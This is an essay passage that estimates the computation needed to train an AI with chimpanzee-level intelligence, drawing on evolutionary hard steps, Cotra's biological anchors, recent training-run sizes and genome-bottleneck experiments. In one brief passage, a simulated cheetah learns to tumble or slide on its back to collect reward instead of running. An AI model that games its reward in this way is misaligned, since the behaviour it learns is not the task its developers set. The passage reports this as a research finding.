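These animals became clever under different conditions. Apes, crows and elephants grow up slowly and live long, which gives them time to learn and to use what they have learned. Amodio and colleagues (2019) point out that this explanation doesn't fit octopuses and other cephalopods, most of which grow up quickly and die young. Moravec suggested that moving around drives the evolution of intelligence, because mobile animals keep meeting new situations. Octopuses, for example, roam and are clever, unlike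 their relatives the clams, which stay put.

None of these cases is ideal evidence about chimpanzee-level intelligence. Octopuses have evolved separately from apes for the longest time, but nobody has shown that they can handle as wide a range of problems. Elephants seem closer to apes in their abilities, but they also share more ancestry with them. Ravens are perhaps the best compromise, with apelike scores on laboratory tests and 300 million years of separate evolution.

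### How these animals could mislead us

In the model, the land and sea branches were independent. Real animals share ancestors, and an ancestor may have had a rare feature that made clever descendants likely. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages and in very different forms, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the ancestor of all animals with eyes already had. If opsins were a fluke, counting the lineages with eyes would badly overstate how easily eyes evolve.

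The wormlike ancestor of humans and octopuses already had neurons. Something about those neurons, or how they connected, may have allowed brains to grow larger and more capable in every branch. If so, octopuses, crows and elephants all owe their intelligence to the same piece of luck. Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein concluded that brains went through five major changes in how they compute over a billion years, according to the Australian National University's *New Publication* (2023). This suggests evolution did more than enlarge an old design, but that design could still have been unusually easy to change.

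If animal intelligence depended on a lucky trait in some ancestor, that luck matters for AI only if engineers lack the trait. Computer models of single neurons already predict the behavior of real ones well, though Shulman and Bostrom warn that the models may be missing something subtle. Artificial networks also improve with size on many tasks. Training would have to show whether that improvement extends to an animal's general competence.

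A lucky change in the environment could also have helped several lineages at once. If intelligent mammals and birds could evolve only after the dinosaurs died out, then the same asteroid gave elephants, ravens and our own ancestors their chance. Elephants and ravens would then be weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily on an ordinary planet. This would matter less to engineers, because training an AI doesn't depend on those ecological conditions.

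Another possibility is that the hard step lies between clever animals and humans. No other surviving species has human-level intelligence, and crows may think in a way that doesn't scale up, just as a chess program's methods can't be extended to doing science. This weakens the argument for human-level AI, but not the case that ape-level intelligence evolves easily. Human uniqueness may not require a hard step, though. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" by taking over the niche and driving their closest rivals to extinction.

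### What the timing can still reveal

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the evolution of intelligent observers probably depended on at least one hard step, meaning an essential development that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. He noticed that when humans appeared, the Earth's age was within a factor of about two of the Sun's total lifetime. There is no obvious reason for the time evolution takes to be related to the lifetime of a star. If observers usually evolved much faster, we should have expected to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter therefore thought that observers usually take far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that Earth is one of the few planets where they evolved in time.

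An example from the economist Robin Hanson, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, shows why we can then learn so little about a step's difficulty from how long it took. Somebody has one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about the attempts that succeed. In those attempts, the two easy locks open quickly, but the three hard ones all take about the same time. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would open in about 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average, because all five locks must open within the hour.

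This is a serious problem for Moravec and Brooks. Along our own line of descent, an evolutionary step that normally takes two billion years will look much like one that normally takes two trillion. A step that happened fairly quickly could also have been very unlikely. We therefore can't use the evolutionary timetable to rank the difficult parts of intelligence by difficulty.

It can limit how many there were. In the basic model, the chance of completing n hard steps within a time T grows in proportion to T^n, as *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) explains. More hard steps therefore push success toward the end of the available time. Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, so among planets that succeed, the share that finish this early is:

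share = 0.8^n

For seven hard steps this is 21%, and for twenty it is about 1%. Carter originally favored one or two. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), raised the number, partly because newer estimates gave the Earth less time before it becomes uninhabitable.

On planets where intelligent life evolves, hard steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over time. Six hard steps in a habitable period of 5.5 billion years would be nearly 800 million years apart on average. The human and octopus lineages have been separate for less time than that. The evolution of animal intelligence since they split could have included one hard step, or with some luck two, but dozens would be very surprising. Shulman and Bostrom are confident that no more than one has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

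Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps. Developments that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times in lineages that left no trace, or the first species to achieve them may have kept later species from doing the same. Humans would then have appeared late because oxygen levels rose late. The researchers offer this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and say they haven't disproved his. The two accounts disagree about how common civilizations are, but neither suggests that evolution needed a long series of improbable steps to get from a worm to a crow.

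However, timing can't reveal luck in a step that evolution gets only one chance to take. Suppose that nervous systems arise quickly on most planets, that the first design takes over every niche, and that only one design in a million can ever support a clever animal. Most planets would then never produce anything cleverer than animals like jellyfish. On the few planets with a suitable design, evolution would proceed at an ordinary pace, and the fossil record would not show that the design was a lucky one. The lucky ancestor could have arisen through a step of this kind, so neither the number of clever lineages nor the dates rule it out.

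### What "easy for evolution" means for training

A development can be easy for evolution and still be far too expensive for a company to reproduce. Suppose that nine in ten planets with worms produce something like a raven within 500 million years. Shulman and Bostrom would count that as easy, even though it takes an enormous number of attempts. About 10^19 insects are alive today, and each one tests a nervous system in a real environment that evolution didn't have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that even a century of steady improvement in computers wouldn't be enough to rerun the search by brute force.

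Engineers wouldn't have to repeat all of evolution. They can reward intelligence directly, arrange tests in order of difficulty, and stop trying changes that have always been fatal. They can also abandon a design that has stopped improving, which is difficult for a lineage because every generation has to survive. Nobody knows how much effort these advantages would save.

If animal intelligence evolved easily, there was probably a smooth path to it through small, useful changes to genomes. Gradient descent may not have such a path, because it adjusts a single network instead. A mutation that makes an animal more curious can help it learn about every new place and object it meets throughout its life. In a training run, curiosity develops only if it improves the network's score on the tasks its developers chose, and by enough that gradient descent can reach it through small adjustments.

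## The computation in evolution and in one animal's lifetime

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known estimate of how much computation, measured in FLOP, it would take to rerun evolution's search on computers. She was estimating the computation needed to train a transformative model, one that could speed up economic growth about tenfold, and she used several amounts of computation from biology as reference points, or anchors. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first ones appeared, and the lifetime anchor is the computation done by one human brain as a person grows up. Both concern human-level abilities, but the same methods give figures for a chimpanzee.

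### Counting worms

Cotra's evolution anchor is the time since the first neurons multiplied by the number of animals alive at any one time and by the computation each performs per second.

Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first nervous systems to the point where animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. For the other two numbers she treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a kind of tiny worm. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today, and she takes 10^21. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, so she credits each worm with roughly 10^4 FLOP per second. The result is:

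10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

The estimate leaves out every animal more intelligent than a worm, but large brains add little to the total over 600 million years. Today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, do almost as much computing as all the nematodes. But there were far fewer humans for most of our history, whereas tiny animals have probably always been about as common as they are now.

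Cotra assumes that a well-run project in 2020 could buy 10^17 FLOP for a dollar. At that price, 10^41 FLOP would cost 10^24 dollars, about ten billion times what the world economy produces in a year.

Shulman and Bostrom had counted insects instead. They assume that each of the world's 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, and multiply the total by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail matters. The most abstract models they list need about 1 FLOP per second for each neuron, and the most detailed need about 10^10. They conclude that a computer would need to perform 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year.

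Those figures are speeds, so they have to be multiplied by the seconds in a year to be compared with Cotra's total. Shulman and Bostrom's inputs also seem to imply a minimum of about 10^34 FLOP per second, rather than 10^31. A year at that speed comes to 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure, while a year at 10^44 FLOP per second comes to 3 × 10^51. The two methods agree only if a very crude model of a neuron is good enough.

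### An estimate from energy

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimate evolution's computation by converting the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into FLOP, rather than by counting animals. They get 6 × 10^40 FLOP if organisms compute as efficiently as the human brain, and 2 × 10^40 if they compute as efficiently as the whole human body. Ahuja and Schmidt regard both figures as upper limits and prefer the lower one, because most organisms should get less computation out of their energy than a person does. An earlier version of this method assumed that organisms compute at Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for a computation, but no animal comes close to that.

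A quick check suggests that the limit of 6 × 10^40 FLOP is less firm than it looks. The Earth receives about 10^17 joules of sunlight per second. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, all the sunlight of the past 10^16 seconds could power 5 × 10^46 FLOP. The lower limit assumes either that only about a millionth of the sunlight powers any computation, or that brains perform far fewer FLOP per joule. The first assumption may well be true, since plants capture only a small part of the light and animals get only a small part of what plants capture. But the limit then depends on ecology as well as physics. In any case, the revision lowers Cotra's figure by only a factor of five, which is small compared with the uncertainty about neurons.

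### The cost of a world

Cotra's total covers only nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a simulation would also need a world for the animals to live in, because neurons respond to what an animal senses. Even a program that plays the board game Go needs a simulated board. Nobody knows how detailed the animals' world would have to be. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, while a £1.2 billion supercomputer built only to model the atmosphere runs at 6 × 10^16. Sempere thinks the evolution anchor could be too low by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and so is less convincing as an upper limit on the computation needed to develop AI.

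One reply is that simulating an environment would add relatively little to the computation the worms already require. Their nervous systems use 10^25 FLOP per second, so another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would raise the total by less than half. Divided over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square meters, that would provide nearly 10^12 FLOP per second for each 10-by-10-meter square, about as much as a powerful graphics card provides. This might be enough for a detailed video game covering the whole planet.

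The same budget, divided among 10^21 worms, provides only 4,000 FLOP per second for each. Simulating a separate world for every worm at 10^11 FLOP per second, a fifth of what Minecraft needs, would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP. The reply works if a few large animals need detailed surroundings and very simple ones are enough for worms.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature would be the best environment for evolving an AI. They suggest an artificial one designed to select for abstract reasoning and problem-solving rather than fast instinctive reactions or highly refined vision. Testing a creature there might take far less computation than simulating its brain over a whole natural lifetime. Cotra also expects environments to need much less computation to run than the models that learn in them.

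This answer is less convincing for a chimpanzee than for a human-level reasoner. A program that proves theorems may never need to see or touch anything, but an artificial ape needs good vision and quick reactions, which Shulman and Bostrom propose to leave out. It would also need an environment with objects that break, slip and get in each other's way. Sempere's objection is therefore strongest for the abilities that humans share with other animals.

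### What a rerun could skip

Other savings would apply to an ape's intelligence as much as to a human's. Engineers wouldn't need to simulate the about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms alive today. Much of early evolution went into the molecules that supply cells with energy, which a computer doesn't need because it runs on electricity. Evolution also makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects, whereas a program could use the results of one trial to choose the next.

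Cotra adds that the size of a natural population depends on how many animals can find food, not on how many are needed to evolve intelligence. Survival and reproduction are also a very noisy test of intelligence, because a clever animal can die of an infection and a stupid one can leave many offspring. Engineers could use smaller populations and a less noisy test.

Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that all such savings together could come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. These would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16. The K computer, which they describe as the most powerful supercomputer of the time, could do 10^16 FLOP in about one second, and that is surely too little to evolve an ape. The highest figure, 10^36, is still billions of times larger than any known training run. This range is too wide to say confidently whether evolution-style search is feasible.

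Cotra estimates a roughly 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough with 2020 training methods. She doesn't expect developers to need the full amount, and sees only a 10% chance that the requirement is near the anchor.

### Nearly all of it comes before the apes

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about 6 or 7 million years ago, about 1% of the way back to the first nervous systems. Suppose their last common ancestor was about as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and the world's animals have always computed at the same rate. Then 99% of the evolution anchor, or 9.9 × 10^40 FLOP, comes before the split.

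The remaining 1% is still far too much to assign to the step from ape to human, because nearly all of it is the computation of worms that had no part in it. A fairer count includes only the brains on the human side. According to Shulman and Bostrom, fewer than 10^7 humans were alive at any one time before farming. If each brain performed 10^15 FLOP per second for all 7 million years, the total would be:

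10^7 brains × 10^15 FLOP per second × 2 × 10^14 seconds = 2 × 10^36 FLOP

This is 1/50,000 of the evolution anchor and is probably too high because earlier members of the lineage had smaller brains.

So if developers have to repeat all of evolution's computation, stopping at the ape saves almost none of it. If they can get an ape's intelligence with less computation, they avoid nearly all of evolution's total. Like evolution's timetable, these shares are a poor guide to difficulty, because most of the 10^41 FLOP went into keeping worms alive.

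### One brain growing up

The lifetime anchor starts from the human brain, which has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Each passes on a signal somewhere between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Cotra's central estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 FLOP per second. She supposes that a person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

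She gives no figure for a chimpanzee, but a rough one is easy to work out. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and a chimpanzee takes about 12 years to grow up. If computation is proportional to brain size, the total is:

(1/3 × 10^15) FLOP per second × 3.8 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

This is a rough estimate, not a published finding. The figure for the brain's computing speed is the least certain part and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The choice of age matters less, since stopping at five years old would give about 5 × 10^22 FLOP and continuing to forty would give about 4 × 10^23.

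### How training runs compare

DeepMind's AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP to learn the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, almost the same as the computation in a chimpanzee's childhood. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) also gives about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It finds that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

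Developers no longer publish such figures for most leading models, so outsiders have to infer them. A commenter on *my picture of the present in ai* estimated them for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. The commenter assumed about 300 megawatts of chips, which can perform around 4 × 10^20 low-precision operations per second. Those chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 40% of their top speed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who also guesses about 10^27 for Mythos, based on Anthropic's total supply of computing power.

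| | Total FLOP | Compared with a chimpanzee's childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee growing up (rough estimate) | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1 |
| AlphaStar | 10^23 | about 1 |
| GPT-3 | 10^23 | about 1 |
| Human growing up | 10^24 | 8 times |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 4,000 times |
| Mythos (unofficial estimate) | 10^27 | 8,000 times |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 8 × 10^17 times |

Cotra doesn't expect engineers to match the brain's efficiency, so she raises the lifetime anchor about a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP for a human. One reason is that artificial learners need far more experience. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. Another reason is that other human inventions tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts,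 and Cotra thinks training a model is more like manufacturing a machine than running a finished one. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects and physics, which a model would have to learn.

The same adjustment puts the chimpanzee at about 10^26 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about four times that much, and training Mythos took about eight times that much if the unofficial estimates are right. On the lifetime anchor, developers already have enough computation to train an AI with the general intelligence of a chimpanzee, even with a thousandfold allowance for inefficiency.

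The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times as large as the Grok 4 run. But the comparison also shows that evolution was wasteful. The world's nervous systems perform 10^25 FLOP per second, so they match the computation of the whole AlphaStar run in a hundredth of a second. Cotra notes that if training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. Instead, it plays StarCraft very well, and other models had already made good progress at recognizing objects and controlling movement. These skills are narrow, but natural selection spent a long time on some of them.

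### Why Cotra doubted the lifetime anchor

In 2020 Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a probability of about 5%, partly because nobody had yet trained a transformative model, even though many companies could have afforded to spend hundreds of times the roughly $1 million that AlphaStar's training cost. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27 FLOP.

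This objection is weaker for an AI with a chimpanzee's intelligence, because companies have had little reason to build one. It still has some force, since a robot with an ape's dexterity and common sense would be worth a great deal.

Her other main doubt concerns what she calls the effective horizon length. This is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made a model better or worse. A language model that predicts the next word gets an answer at every word, so its horizon is about a second or less. If a model runs a business for a year and only then learns how much profit it made, its horizon could be as long as a year. Longer horizons make training more expensive, because each useful piece of feedback takes more computation to obtain:

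training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per second of experience, H is the effective horizon in seconds, and D is the number of horizons of experience required for training. D grows with the number of parameters, P. In one example, Cotra uses D = 1,700 × P^0.8.

Her example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She supposes it would need to be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per second. D is then about 6.5 × 10^10. People take hours to learn a game well, so she sets the horizon at one hour, and training takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. The same model would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP with a horizon of one second and 2 × 10^29 with a horizon of one year.

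Cotra suspects that an animal's way of learning has a very long horizon. Gradient descent needs far more experience than an animal does, and she doubts that researchers can just write down a better rule. They would have to use meta-learning, which means training a system to get better at learning new tasks. But to find out which of two similar systems learns better, they have to let both learn something. Dogs take months to learn to guide blind people or herd sheep. Evolution needed about a generation to compare two learners, which for many of our ancestors meant months or years.

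If the same holds for AI, a lifetime's computation would be far too little, because it would be enough to produce one learner and see how well it did, but not to find out how to improve it. For a model with human-level abilities, Cotra's middle estimates are 10^31 FLOP with horizons of seconds or minutes, 3 × 10^34 with horizons of around nine hours, and 10^38 with horizons of around a year. She assigns a combined probability of 65% to these three possibilities and 10% to a genome anchor, which keeps the long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters.

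By Cotra's formula, training a chimpanzee-sized model would take about a seventh as much compute as training a human-sized one, because a model a third as large performs a third as many FLOP per second and also needs less experience. Her range of 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP becomes roughly 10^30 to 10^37. The difference between an ape's brain and a human's changes the estimate far less than whether the horizon is seconds or a year.

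### Why the horizon might be short

Cotra also gives reasons for optimism. A skill that takes a long time to use may be made of parts that are quick to learn. She imagines a game in which a creature with a complicated body earns a point for moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move is hard, but the creature gets quick feedback on each attempt. It also has to learn to keep going left, which takes 10,000 steps per attempt but is simple enough that a few attempts may be enough. If the creature needs 1,000 lessons of about one step each for every long one, the average lesson takes about 11 steps instead of 10,000.

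Real training runs sometimes work this way. Matches of the video game Dota 2 last about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good in close fighting that its mediocre long-term strategy didn't matter much.

Much of what a chimpanzee can do seems to fit this pattern. Gripping a branch or following a moving cup gives feedback within seconds. Learning how to learn is a harder case because the benefit can take much longer to appear. A habit of handling unfamiliar objects, for example, may bring no benefit for months, until one of them turns out to be useful as a tool. But the habit could be simple, and if so, training might produce it from few examples.

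The average horizon depends heavily on the assumed mixture. In one of Cotra's models, some fraction of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to those with the next shortest, and so on, with horizons ranging from one second to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20%. Nobody has measured the fraction for an animal's abilities.

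### What has happened since 2020

Cotra forecast human-level AI in the 2050s, which by 2026 looked far too late. Alexander attributes most of the error to an underestimate of the growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation available multiplied by the improvement in how efficiently training uses it. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to figures based on Epoch AI's data. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

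Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of chips, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that get the same result from less computation. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by 200%, or tripled, each year. Her main source had measured how quickly the computation needed for training fell on an image-recognition task that AI had already mastered in 2012. Later research found that progress is much faster on harder tasks, where researchers have not yet found most of the easy improvements. Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part of her forecast.

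Alexander reports that John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of Cotra's model, and its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The review gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's own figure is 10^41.

Faster algorithmic progress also lowers the estimates for a chimpanzee. If efficiency triples every year for six years, training becomes about 700 times as efficient. A chimpanzee-sized model with short horizons, which would have needed 10^30 FLOP in 2020, then needs about 2 × 10^27, only about twice the unofficial estimate for Mythos. With horizons of around a year, the figure is still above 10^34, far out of reach.

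It is doubtful whether the full 700-fold improvement applies to training an AI with an ape's abilities. Researchers measured it on leading AI models, most of which work mainly with text. Cotra suspected that progress on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks would overstate progress toward general abilities. She turned out to be too cautious about language models, but may still be right about a system that has to see, move and learn from its own mistakes.

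The need for long horizons also looks less certain than it did. Alexander points out that AI systems can now do many tasks that take people hours. The length of the tasks a model can finish is related to the effective horizon of its training, though the two are not the same. Most of a language model's training is pretraining, which has a very short horizon. If these models can go on to do a day's programming after much less training on longer tasks, then skills learned over short horizons carry over to long ones better than one might have feared. But programming is a favorable case, because a computer can check the work automatically and people have written a great deal about how to do it, while no comparable instructions exist for what a chimpanzee does.

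### Equal totals, different learners

AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP, roughly as many as a chimpanzee's brain uses during childhood, but AlphaStar can only play StarCraft. That much computation might still be enough for a chimpanzee's intelligence. AlphaStar may have been the wrong kind of learner, or it may have been the right kind but had only one game to learn from.

How a training run divides its computation between network size and data also matters. The commenter who estimated 10^27 FLOP for Mythos thinks the best use of that amount would be a model with about 1.2 × 10^12 parameters active at a time, trained on 120 word-pieces for each of them, or 1.4 × 10^14 in all. A person reading three word-pieces per second would need about 1.5 million years to read that much. If a chimpanzee has a third as many synapses as a human, it has at least 3 × 10^13, and it grows up in 12 years.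 AI developers therefore train a smaller network than a chimpanzee's brain on far more experience.

A model could therefore use thousands of times as much computation as a chimpanzee and still need far more attempts to learn how a new latch works. More computation would help only if developers could use it to make the model learn in fewer attempts, for example by training a larger network or using meta-learning.

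The lifetime anchor starts at birth, so it leaves out the computation that went into evolving the newborn's brain. But the evolution anchor includes the computation of every worm in the past 600 million years, whether or not it contributed anything to the chimpanzee's brain.

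## What the genome supplies before an animal learns

However much computation went into evolving the chimpanzee, nearly everything evolution passes on to a newborn must fit in a genome of about 750 megabytes. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) compares the size of a genome to that of about an hour of streaming video. A training run that starts from random numbers has to make up for whatever the genome contributes to intelligence.

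### Why the genome can't list a brain's connections

A genome is a string of base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, so it carries two bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 of them:

3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 megabytes

The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so it takes 37 bits to specify which of them a connection leads to. Zador counts 10^14 connections:

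10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

A list of every connection in a human brain would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in the human genome, even if the whole genome were used to specify the brain's wiring. The list would also leave out how strong each connection is. A chimpanzee's genome is about as long as a human's, so if a chimpanzee's brain has 3 × 10^13 connections, the list for its brain would be nearly 200,000 times too long.

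A genome has room to list every connection in a small brain. The worm C. elegans has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which could be listed in fewer than 10^5 bits, and worms of the same strain have largely the same wiring. A large brain has too many connections to list, so genes can only supply rules for growing them.

So genes can't have set most of the individual connections in an adult chimpanzee's brain. Experience still may not have supplied most of what makes the animal clever, because a few bits of information can matter more than a billion others. A genome can work like a recipe, which is much shorter than a description of where every crumb of the cake ends up. Genome length isn't a hard limit either, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as a human's. Zador suggests that a short genome may be an advantage, because it favors general rules over details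 that work in only one situation.

### What fits in 750 megabytes

The simplest wiring rule Zador gives connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbors, which produces a grid of any size. More useful rules might make connections depend on chemical markers on cell surfaces, or repeat one small circuit across a whole region. In the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, the areas for sight and hearing are wired so similarly that both may use the same basic circuit.

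A learning rule can also be short. It might specify only how a connection changes when the neurons at its two ends are active together, with trillions of connections then set through experience. Zador's most extreme example is an instruction to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible. That instruction takes one sentence, but finding the network still requires a search, so a rule like this saves space in the genome without reducing the amount of learning needed.

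Drives such as hunger and curiosity determine what an animal tries to achieve, and reflexes give it ready-made responses. Mice defend themselves against shapes that suddenly loom above them, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) adds the example of turtles, which head for the sea as soon as they hatch.

Other inborn structure gives learning a starting point. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, certain brain cells immediately begin to map the new place, although no genome could contain a map of that particular place. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but have to learn which face belongs to whom.

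Zador goes further and argues that most animal behavior doesn't come from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a young spider is ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own species. Such abilities have an obvious evolutionary advantage. If two species are equally capable as adults, but one starts life at 98% of its adult performance and the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month and breed.

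Training a network has to do what both evolution and learning do for an animal. Zador therefore thinks "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on examples paired with right answers.

Zador's examples fit colts better than chimpanzees, which take about 12 years to grow up and can open puzzle boxes unlike anything their ancestors met. An inborn program for digging burrows would not help an animal open one. Zador accepts that learning has the advantage where conditions change within a lifetime. For instance, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit trees are. His evidence is strongest for particular behaviors, but a chimpanzee's intelligence is general because it extends beyond particular behaviors.

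### Squeezing a network through a small code

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), including Zador, tested whether a short code can produce a network that is skilled before any training. They used a small network as the genome and a larger one as the brain. The small network takes the labels of two neurons in the large one and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons sets all the connections in the large network.

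To find a good code, the researchers trained the large network briefly, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They used the small network to generate a new large one, and began again. For a task of recognizing handwritten digits, they went around this loop 500 times. They then tested newly generated networks on images that had played no part in the training:

| Task | How many times smaller the code was | Score before further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
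|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. The smallest code for digits used 613 numbers to generate a network with 636,010. In the video game BeamRider, a network generated from a code about 3,500 times smaller than the network itself played almost perfectly in its first few games. But a chimpanzee's genome has to encode a brain that does far more, with a compression of nearly 200,000 times.

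The code gave networks a head start without making them learn faster. On the photographs, they improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had already reached the same score. The head start only sometimes carried over to new tasks. The code for digits made networks slightly slower to learn to recognize clothes. The code for photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, but copying the whole trained network worked just as well.

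Compression did help a simulated cheetah rewarded for running. Ordinary training often taught it to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned plenty of reward. Cheetahs whose networks were generated from a code about a fifth the size of the full network ran normally, and adapted faster when gravity increased by half. This fits Zador's suggestion that a short code favors solutions that keep working when conditions change.

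The inborn skill itself came from training, which is the most important point for the question of training alone. Gradient descent trained the large network and then compressed it into the small code, whereas an animal can't write what it has learned into its genes. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce something like an inborn ability, at least for one narrow task at a time. Engineers may not need the small code, since they can copy all of a trained network's parameters into the next one.

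Evolution can also select for fast learning rather than for skill at birth. Researchers have imitated this with small networks that had to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Each network trained for a while before the researchers scored it, but its offspring inherited the parameters it had started with. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task before training, but they could learn it in about 150 passes through the data instead of about 1,600. A single line of descent went through 400,000 training passes to achieve this saving of about 1,450. The networks had also evolved on this same task, so they might not have learned other tasks quickly.

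### Learning from scratch under inborn guidance

Byrnes agrees that animals inherit a great deal, but he thinks most of the inherited content sits in a small part of the brain. On his account, the cortex and several other large regions, which make up more than 90% of the human brain's volume, learn from scratch. He means that their output, like an untrained network's, is useless until they learn. Genes still determine their layout and how they learn. The hypothalamus and brainstem, two small regions, contain the inborn reflexes and drives and steer the learning regions with signals such as pain and pleasure.

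A colt's early walking is compatible with this, since its brainstem and spinal cord could manage the first steps while its cortex was still learning. The similar wiring for sight and hearing also fits, because two regions that apply the same learning method to different inputs would look much alike. Faces are harder to explain, because humans and other primates have, as Zador points out, a particular area of cortex for recognizing them. On Byrnes's account, that area would have to arise through learning, perhaps because infants are born with a tendency to look at faces and the area receives the right inputs.

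AI developers usually train a model on a simple loss, such as its error in predicting the next word. In a 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested that much of what evolution built into the brain may be rewards and other training signals, with different ones for different parts of the brain and stages of development.

Genes can't refer directly to things an animal has yet to learn about. They can't specify a reward for getting on well with a particular neighbor, for example, because nothing in the newborn's cortex represents that neighbor yet. But they could build a crude detector for anything long that slithers. Whenever the detector fires, the young chimpanzee freezes, and its cortex learns what tends to happen just before it fires. Soon a rustle in dry leaves is enough to frighten the chimpanzee. A few simple detectors could influence a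 lot of later learning this way.

If Byrnes and Marblestone are right, training could produce most of what a chimpanzee's brain contains. Engineers would still have to supply a good learning method and a suitable set of drives. Both might take little code, but nobody has a complete list of the drives, and a short program can be very hard to find.

### Chicks and machines that see the same things

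When an animal learns faster than a machine, it is hard to tell whether the animal is a better learner or just had better experience to learn from. Researchers at Indiana University address this by giving animals and machines the same experience. They use newborn chicks because chicks can live without a parent, which lets the researchers control everything the chicks see from the moment they hatch.

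*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) builds on an earlier experiment in which chicks hatched in darkness and spent a week in a chamber with one virtual object, which rotated through 60 degrees on a screen. Young chicks imprint on such an object, meaning they become attached to it and stay near it. In the second week, the chicks could choose between their own object, often shown from a new angle, and an unfamiliar one. They recognized their object from all 11 new angles.

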